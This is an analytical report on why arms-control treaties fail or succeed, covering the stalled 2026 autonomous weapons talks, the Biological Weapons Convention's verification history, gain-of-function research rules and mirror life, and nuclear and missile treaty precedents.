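Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but do not think it gives soldiers or engineers enough guidance. The ICRC regretted that the September report repeated general principles without turning them into operational instructions. Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to circle over a valley. The law requires feasible precautions to protect civilians but sets no limit on how old the commander's information about the valley may be, so two armies could in good faith choose different limits. Austria worried about a "myriad of national approaches" that would undermine the law,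 and New Zealand wanted common obligations and standards.

Turkey, which opposes a binding instrument, unintentionally provided another argument for one. It joined the consensus in September on the understanding that references to legal reviews applied to each state only under its own obligations. The treaty that requires states to review new weapons is the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Turkey, the United States, Israel and India are not parties to it. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy, but some countries that say existing law is enough have no written duty under that law to conduct such reviews.

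Russia's claim about protecting civilians may be true of some weapons. A missile that homes only on radar could well be safer for a nearby village than an artillery barrage. That is a reason to put such a missile in the second tier, where states could keep it, but it doesn't justify allowing a drone whose behavior nobody can predict. The two-tier approach was meant to treat these weapons differently.

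None of the main opponents mentioned verification in September, although it would be a serious problem. A software setting may be the only difference between a drone that asks a person for permission to fire and one that doesn't, so inspectors would have to examine the code and could not be sure nobody would change it afterwards. Turkey came closest to raising the issue when it said nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would probably have complicated a treaty with inspectors. But these talks broke down over whether to have rules at all, before anyone had to decide how to check compliance.

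Singapore took a position between the two camps. It shared the "aspiration" for binding rules but said a premature treaty would have little effect if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Austria, Ireland and Mexico saw no excuse for waiting after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC's delegate told the meeting that the group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

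### The review conference of November 2026

The review conference nearly failed before it began. The European Union, an observer at CCW meetings, had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas because Russia demanded limits on when observers could speak. It also wanted an assurance that the whole observer segment would stop if any state complained of "politicised" remarks. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers say, and that the United States also objected. On 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference.

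On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, had called for a strict mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The coalition proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Most states at the conference backed a slower timetable, ending in 2028.

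By midweek the campaigners had counted 98 states on their side. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calls them all supporters, but Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Some may also be outside the CCW. In August the campaign counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, but only 66 of them were CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Even on a cautious reading, most of the CCW's 128 parties wanted negotiations.

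The table, based on Løvold's account of the conference, follows the mandate through the last two days. Much of the drafting took place in private, so his account of who asked for what relies largely on what people in the room told him.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What changed | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding "protocol" by 2028 | Starting point | Clear majority |
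| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Both the negotiations and the treaty became optional | United States and Russia |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | New rules became secondary | Unclear; a compromise text |
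| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | First the certainty of a treaty disappeared, then the presumption | The majority, as concessions to the United States and Russia |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | No mention of binding force | The majority, as a further concession |
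| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate"; no "prohibitions and restrictions" | The promise of negotiations and the two tiers disappeared | Russia |

The conference adopted the result just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The head of the Russian delegation had reportedly insisted he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Delegates suspected this was a tactic.

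The majority probably lost more by accepting the noun "instrument" in the mandate of the CCW's expert group than by accepting the verb "elaborate", although Russia fought hardest over the verb. "Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly used the same word in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the cybercrime convention. But that committee was told to elaborate a "convention", while the CCW group has to elaborate an "instrument", which could turn out to be a political declaration. Members will decide on its legal form only when the drafting is finished, and they must do so by consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028.

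The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, which required only elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would settle none of the open issues, and little in the new text would force the group to decide.

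The United States bears an uncertain share of the blame. It opposed a timetable for a binding treaty before the conference and helped to weaken the text during it. But on the last night Russia reportedly refused the final phrases, so the American delegation never had to show whether it would have accepted them.

### How far do armies already use such weapons?

Armies have used some autonomous weapons for decades, mainly against radars and incoming missiles. Most recently, cheap drones that can finish an attack without their pilot have become more common. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes drones that could keep tracking and strike a target chosen by a human operator, even if jamming cut off communications. Armies have a strong reason to buy them, because jamming may make a drone that depends on a radio link useless at the front.

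AI also helps armies choose targets for ordinary weapons. According to NV, The Washington Post reported that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that Israel used AI extensively in Gaza. These systems are not autonomous weapons, since a person still orders each strike. But someone who has to approve hundreds of suggestions a day may have little time to check each one. The deleted requirement to verify targets would have addressed this.

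There is much less public evidence of weapons that hunt for people without human control. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones used in Libya in 2020 had been programmed to attack without a link to their operator, but it did not establish whether they had killed anyone in that mode. Video of an attack rarely shows whether a person or a program made the final choice, so outsiders would struggle to prove that it was a program.

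### Would voluntary rules be easier?

If the main powers objected only to legal obligations, they should find voluntary declarations easier to accept, and at first they did. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague, and later that year more than forty countries joined a separate American declaration with guidelines on testing, training and human responsibility. But China did not endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

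At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI. The refusal is awkward for the United States, which recommends voluntary norms instead of a treaty. It may have objected to that text, or to international commitments on military AI more generally. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard argues that governments have become stuck on whether to have a treaty and need a more nuanced approach. That advice is sensible, but the summit in Spain shows that governments can also reject documents milder than a treaty.

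### Could other states make a treaty without the CCW?

The day before the November conference opened, Løvold reported that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, was urging Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process". Her models were the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing governments negotiated outside the CCW. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the cybercrime convention.

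A less drastic route may exist inside the CCW. In September Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, so no single state could veto the start of talks. But the conference would still have to adopt a text, and the states that insist on consensus now would presumably insist on it there.

Several governments oppose moving the talks out of the CCW, though not all of them oppose a treaty. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned that moving the talks would deepen divisions. South Korea wanted to keep all the major powers involved, and India objected to parallel sets of rules. Russia, which can veto any decision in the CCW, called discussion in other forums "counterproductive".

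A treaty without the major powers could still settle questions that the CCW has left open. Its members could agree on how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets, whether it may ever target people, and what tests it must pass. They could refuse to buy or export weapons that break these rules, which would matter to manufacturers if the members included large customers. Armies that operate alongside the members' forces might also have to adapt.

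A treaty would not bind the United States, Russia, China, Israel or India unless they joined, and they are among the countries most likely to develop and use these weapons. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states most easily give up weapons they do not much need. Drones that resist jamming have become more useful during the talks, and a country that expects to face them in a war would take a considerable risk by renouncing its own.

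The number of members with serious arms industries would therefore matter more than the total number of members. France and Germany both joined the October call for negotiations, but those negotiations would take place inside the CCW. In September Germany said the CCW was the right place for the issue, and France was willing to work towards any mandate that could win consensus. If neither would negotiate outside the CCW, most members of a separate treaty would be countries that build few of these weapons.

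## Why does biology have a weapons ban but no inspections and no treaty on gain-of-function research?

The talks on autonomous weapons broke down before anyone had to design inspections. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons completely in 1972 and later spent more than six years writing rules for inspectors, which the United States then rejected. Governments have never negotiated limits on research that could make a natural pathogen more dangerous.

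Article I of the BWC allows germs and toxins only for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. Members had nine months to destroy any stocks. The treaty took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states (Foreign Policy Blogs, 2025). A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the Soviet Union was one of them.

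### Why the 1972 treaty left out inspectors

Diplomats had long discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, since most governments thought them much less useful than chemical ones. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, spread differently depending on the weather and can infect the side that released them. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the American offensive programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that the programme would promote a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

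Britain said at the time that verification was not technically possible. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can grow the same bacteria in the same tanks, and a state that keeps one vial can grow a new stockpile from it. The British draft would have let the UN investigate reported use of biological weapons, but the Soviet Union objected, and the final treaty left complaints to the Security Council. The United States accepted this because it had already given up its own weapons and expected to lose little if others cheated. The bargain fits Lamberth and Scharre's view that states most easily give up weapons they do not value, but it assumed that Soviet leaders valued these weapons as little as Nixon did.

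### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and within about two years set up Biopreparat, an agency that made medicines and vaccines as a cover for weapons work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Foreign governments learned the programme's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence.

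In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the BWC was a closed deal with very little chance of detecting violations. Western intelligence services failed for about fifteen years to establish the extent of one of the world's largest weapons programmes, so a smaller one would probably have been even harder to discover. But this doesn't prove that inspectors would have succeeded.

The evidence from actual visits is mixed. In January 1991, American and British experts who knew from Pasechnik what to look for toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw test chambers that were hard to explain as vaccine research, but their hosts denied everything and restricted what they could examine. Under a 1992 agreement, the United States, Britain and Russia began visiting one another's non-military sites. Russian visitors went to a Pfizer drug plant in Indiana that the American government had built during the Second World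 War to produce germ weapons, and they treated that history as grounds for suspicion. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended within a few years.

UN inspectors had more success in Iraq, where they discovered that the country had imported far more of the nutrient used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme, and a defection a few weeks later exposed the rest. Inspectors can therefore detect a biological weapons programme through its supplies even if its factories look legitimate. However, this took four years in a defeated country that had no right to refuse inspections.

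### What the protocol would have required

In 1991 BWC members asked a group of experts whether verification was feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone, but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in January 1995. In March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. It had three main elements:

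- States would declare the sites most relevant to the treaty every year, including biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants.
- Inspectors would make short, announced visits to a random selection of declared sites, and the host would control what they saw. Other visits would deal with doubts about a declaration.
- A member could demand an investigation of a suspicious outbreak, an alleged attack or a suspect site. A council of member states would have to approve an investigation of a site.

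The two-day visits were meant to make false declarations risky; nobody expected them to uncover a weapon. A government hiding weapons work inside a declared vaccine plant would need staff, records and equipment consistent with its declaration whenever visitors came. If it used an undeclared site instead, the site's existence would already be a violation, and a defector's tip or satellite images could justify an investigation. The visits would not have solved the detection problem, but they would have made cheating harder and given states a way to follow up suspicions.

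### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text and that no amendments would fix it. He argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The review conference then under way could not agree on a final document and suspended its work for a year.

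American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A company's most valuable secret may be a strain of bacteria or its ideal growing conditions, and a trained visitor might learn about either by walking through the plant. But Britain, which also had a large drug industry, still supported the protocol. British officials had run trial visits and believed a host could protect such secrets. Industry's fears help explain why American negotiators kept weakening the visits during the 1990s, but they don't explain well why the United States rejected the whole protocol, which already gave the host so much control.

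In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that a Pentagon team had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy. Officials told the newspaper that keeping such biodefence projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Article I makes an exception for germs with a protective purpose but not for weapons, so declaring the bomblet honestly could have led others to accuse the United States of breaking the treaty.

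The germ factory also supports the American doubts about the protocol's effectiveness, since its builders had bought the parts without attracting attention. The protocol could be both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for American laboratories, as the United States claimed, although critics found the combination of objections suspicious. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies that a stronger protocol would have made the secrecy problem worse for the United States.

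Of the American reasons for rejecting the protocol, doubt that inspections would work has lasted longest. George W. Bush's government disliked arms treaties in general, and in 2001, the year it rejected the protocol, it also announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Barack Obama's government did not share that dislike, but it also declined to revive the protocol in 2009. Biodefence secrecy probably made the 2001 rejection more emphatic, while the belief that inspections would not work kept later governments from reopening the question. Neither reason fully explains the outcome, because Britain had similar technology and secrets but made a different choice.

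The protocol might have failed even with American support. China, Iran and several other countries wanted it to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused to do. Russia wanted a list of agents with permitted quantities, but other countries feared the list would become a guide to how much a state could keep. The negotiators worked by consensus, so either dispute could have blocked the text.

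### An AI system to verify the ban?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) describes the speech as a real change in tone, because American officials had responded to earlier calls for binding verification with tepid and ambiguous statements. But by December he could find no further action from the administration.

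Fluegel thinks AI could search public information for signs of hidden programmes, but nobody he describes expects it to solve the verification problem alone. Software that compares scientific papers, purchases and satellite images might detect something like Iraq's excess nutrient imports. It cannot show what happens inside a closed laboratory unless someone supplies the data. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* also points out that an AI system cannot create a verification regime that the treaty's members have not agreed to.

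### The bird flu experiments of 2011

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because they catch and transmit flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from one person to another, and some virologists doubted that it could ever spread easily among mammals. The experiments showed that a few genetic changes could be enough to let it spread between mammals, but not that the altered viruses would cause a deadly human pandemic. In Fouchier's study, for example, the ferrets that caught the virus through the air survived.

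The US government asked its advisory board on biosecurity whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the work. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had good reason to see those details, but no system existed for sharing them selectively. A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured full publication after a delay. In March 2012 the board changed its mind and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad.

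Researchers working on H5N1 voluntarily stopped gain-of-function experiments in January 2012. They intended to pause for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the American rules that came after it ended. The pause shows that a small scientific community can stop quickly without a treaty, but its members also decided for themselves when to start again.

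### How the American rules kept changing

The United States funded much of this research and has changed its rules repeatedly since.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Agencies had to review seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
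| December 2017 | New review process | Ended the pause; health officials reviewed projects likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Extended special reviews to more studies, from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk research | Bars federal funding for research with any of seven outcomes and replaces the earlier policies |

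The 2014 pause followed several accidents at government laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The pause stopped some work that few people considered dangerous, such as a project that adapted the MERS virus to mice to test treatments. Officials soon exempted several projects of this kind. Under the process that replaced the pause, only a handful of projects went to special review. The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan led to the 2024 rules, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

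Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 120 days to write a replacement for those rules, which were only just taking effect. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a policy and that there were signs the National Institutes of Health was still funding risky virus research. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to any biological agent, not just those on a fixed list. It bans research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect, helping it to spread or survive, changing which hosts or tissues it infects,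 making its hosts more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent. If an outcome is only a "non-trivial" possibility, a new independent board must first review the project. The policy gives no figure for either level of risk, although the difference determines whether a project is reviewed or banned.

Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls into these categories, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The government can make access for these checks a condition of funding, but no state can impose that condition on a rival's laboratories. The policy does not ban privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal money must report any such experiments to the government. It also exempts most purely computational research.

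Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place. The suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics cite these projects as evidence that the rules stop the wrong research.

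### Is the research worth the risk?

Scientists who defend gain-of-function research say it helps them predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare treatments. The bird flu experiments identified genetic changes that health officials can look for in wild viruses. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strict oversight but warns that shutting down all research in the new policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

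Opponents answer that viruses may evolve the same traits through other mutations, so a list of known mutations has limited value as a warning. They also point out that researchers can answer some questions with weakened viruses or isolated proteins. Their main worry is an accident. The influenza strain that caused the 1977 pandemic was almost identical to viruses from the early 1950s, and most researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still disagree over whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal. Laboratory safety measures also cannot stop someone else from misusing a published method.

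In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory doing gain-of-function research would start a pandemic. From American records, they estimated that about two laboratory workers are infected for every 1,000 years that a high-containment laboratory operates. They used influenza models to estimate a 5 to 60 per cent chance that each infection would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. For ten laboratories over ten years, the total risk would be about 1 to 10 per cent. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory had much better protection than average, and calculated a risk many orders of magnitude lower.

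Too few accidents have occurred to show which estimate is closer. The case for restricting the most extreme experiments still seems stronger, because a pandemic could kill millions, while the benefits of any one experiment are modest and often available in other ways. The case is much weaker for ordinary infectious disease research, which loosely worded rules can also cover. Even Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter controls for years, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told the same reporters that she thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general.

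### Why has nobody negotiated a treaty on it?

The BWC cannot settle this dispute because it permits research done for peaceful purposes, and Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to understand how a pandemic might begin. The treaty also contains no safety standards, so a reckless but well-meant experiment does not violate it.

A few people have proposed binding international rules. In 2007 a University of Maryland group led by John Steinbruner designed a system in which an international authority would have to approve the most dangerous experiments, and national or local bodies would review the rest. No government took it up. The first full draft of the WHO's pandemic treaty, from February 2023, would have required states to apply international standards to laboratories that alter organisms to make them more transmissible or harmful, but it would not have prohibited any experiment. The final agreement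 mentions managing laboratory risks only in general terms.

The 2026 American policy encourages a "global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, and the administration has called on other countries to adopt similar restrictions, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. The administration has not proposed a treaty. The policy also ends federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Whatever the security reasons, this means the government can no longer influence how laboratories there operate by attaching safety conditions to its grants.

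The obstacles to a treaty on weapons only partly explain why there is so little interest in one on gain-of-function research. An inspector would have trouble recognising a forbidden experiment, but governments have not got far enough to argue about inspectors. They have mostly treated the research as a matter of laboratory safety and science funding, which their health and science ministries handle domestically. Campaigners could also get results faster by persuading one large funder than by persuading nearly 190 states. The United States has redefined the research it wants to control several times in fourteen years, so negotiators would have no settled definition to start from.

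The risk is international because a virus that escapes in one country can kill people in others. A state that bans gain-of-function research gives up the benefits but is still exposed to accidents elsewhere. This is a good argument for common rules, and unlike the argument from an arms race, it applies even if the states aren't rivals.

### The BWC talks in late 2026

The BWC's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. It has to make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific developments and peaceful cooperation, in time for the next review conference in 2027. The group had 60 meeting days over four years and had used 50 by February 2026. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the talks for CBW Events, nearly used "arguing over phrasing while biothreats develop" as the heading for his last summary of the February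 session.

By the August session, delegates had agreed on almost every sub-paragraph about what future verification talks might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These sub-paragraphs set an agenda for more discussion but don't commit any government to accept inspectors. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a body to review new science, but also a continuing dispute over transfers of materials and technology. Some governments want easier access for peaceful purposes, and others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. The same disagreement hindered the protocol in 2001.

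The working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention has its tenth session scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, which will use up its last five days of meeting time (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*). In a video message to the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

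### A pandemic agreement without its annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any state yet. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and did not take part in the final negotiations.

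The annex would create a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In the past, developing countries have shared virus samples and then waited for vaccines that richer countries had bought first. Manufacturers in the system would make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

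Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen sharing missed their original deadline of May 2026, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says they now aim to finish by May 2027. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, who would supervise the system and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The annex would govern how countries share pathogens, but it would not limit what scientists may do to them.

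### Could states ban mirror-image bacteria before anyone makes them?

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it. A group of 38 scientists warned of the danger to other living things (*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, CNRS Le journal).

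Nobody has made a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it might become possible in ten to thirty years. Some of the scientists who think it possible are campaigning to ban or heavily restrict the research (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*). The American policy of July 2026 bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. But 虎嗅网 reports that, as of September, no government had passed a law against creating them and scientists disagreed about a ban.

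Creating mirror bacteria should be easier to prohibit than other gain-of-function research. A natural microbe does not turn into a mirror one by accident, so a treaty could define the forbidden organism regardless of why it was made. No army depends on mirror bacteria, and they have little military value because they might destroy the crops of whoever used them as well as the enemy's. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that almost everyone considers creating them "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

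The hard part of banning mirror bacteria is deciding which of the earlier steps to ban. Mirror-image molecules may lead to better medicines, and chemists already make them for that purpose. A ban on only the finished bacterium would let researchers develop every component until just the last step remained, while a ban that began earlier would give up some of the medical benefits. Governments could start the ban somewhere in between, such as at a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. They have more time to decide than they had with gain-of-function research, where the disputed experiments came before the rules.

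## What was different about the technologies that did get treaties?

In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had fielded them. Any explanation of why other dangerous technologies lack treaties also has to account for successes like this one.

The failed talks all concerned technologies with civilian uses, most of them worked by consensus, and at least one major power objected in each. But nuclear and chemical technology also have large civilian uses, and the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the chemical weapons treaty by consensus. Civilian uses and consensus rules therefore cannot be enough to stop a treaty, which would not be clear from studying only the failures. One strength of Vaynman and Volpe's classification is that it covers both failures and successes.

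Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles are especially useful comparisons. In both cases, a first attempt at a treaty failed and a later one succeeded, so we can ask what changed in between.

### Nuclear weapons, 1946 and 1968

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was running. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for countries that broke the rules.

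Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, wanted the opposite order, with states first outlawing atomic bombs and destroying existing ones within three months, then working out controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

Soviet leaders had reason to fear foreign inspectors in a closed country, but a less intrusive plan might have failed too. The Baruch Plan would have stopped the existing Soviet bomb programme, while the United States would have kept its weapons for an unspecified time and would always have known how to build them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

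The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less of countries that already had nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep theirs and had only a general duty to pursue disarmament talks. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear programmes, though they could still enrich uranium and produce plutonium under inspection.

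Nuclear technology is hard to check from a distance because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make the core of a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that what goes on inside nuclear facilities is "usually impossible to determine without inspection". They argue that states tolerated inspectors because nuclear work is set apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector can visit every reactor in a country and learn little about its tanks, aircraft or other factories.

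In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear companies, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces. They also thought inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

This explains why countries without the bomb could accept inspectors. It doesn't show that nuclear rivals would open their arsenals to each other, because the treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to allow inspections of their weapons. The superpowers also shared an interest in keeping the bomb from others, and they pressured reluctant governments to join.

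At first, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty, accepted inspections and still came close to building a bomb at secret sites. Governments responded with an additional protocol that makes it much easier for inspectors to investigate undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure of this stronger system. But he counts only a few known attempts at serious violations, and a country that cheated without being caught would not appear in the record.

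President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, but this is not all due to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because American promises to defend allies also discouraged some countries from building their own. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, but *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that other states did not rush to follow.

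Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. Its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that parliament was ready to pass an exit law as soon as the country's leaders decided to withdraw.

The treaty's 2026 review conference had already ended without agreement, the third in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Vaynman and Volpe consider the risk from nuclear inspections modest because the information would mainly help an enemy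 target nuclear sites. Governments may now take that risk more seriously, whether or not inspection data helped the attackers.

### When missiles stopped looking like space rockets

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites could already find Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet military and space programmes shared "the same boosters and launching facilities", according to a 1962 intelligence report. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both missile bases and space centres. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

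Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Space rockets grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites, while armies moved their missiles into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped the number of launchers, which each side could count from space.

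Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets more than better satellites. The 1971 intelligence report supports them, because it concentrates on physical differences. But the balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have made Soviet inferiority permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. Because these changes came in the same years, the case cannot show which mattered more.

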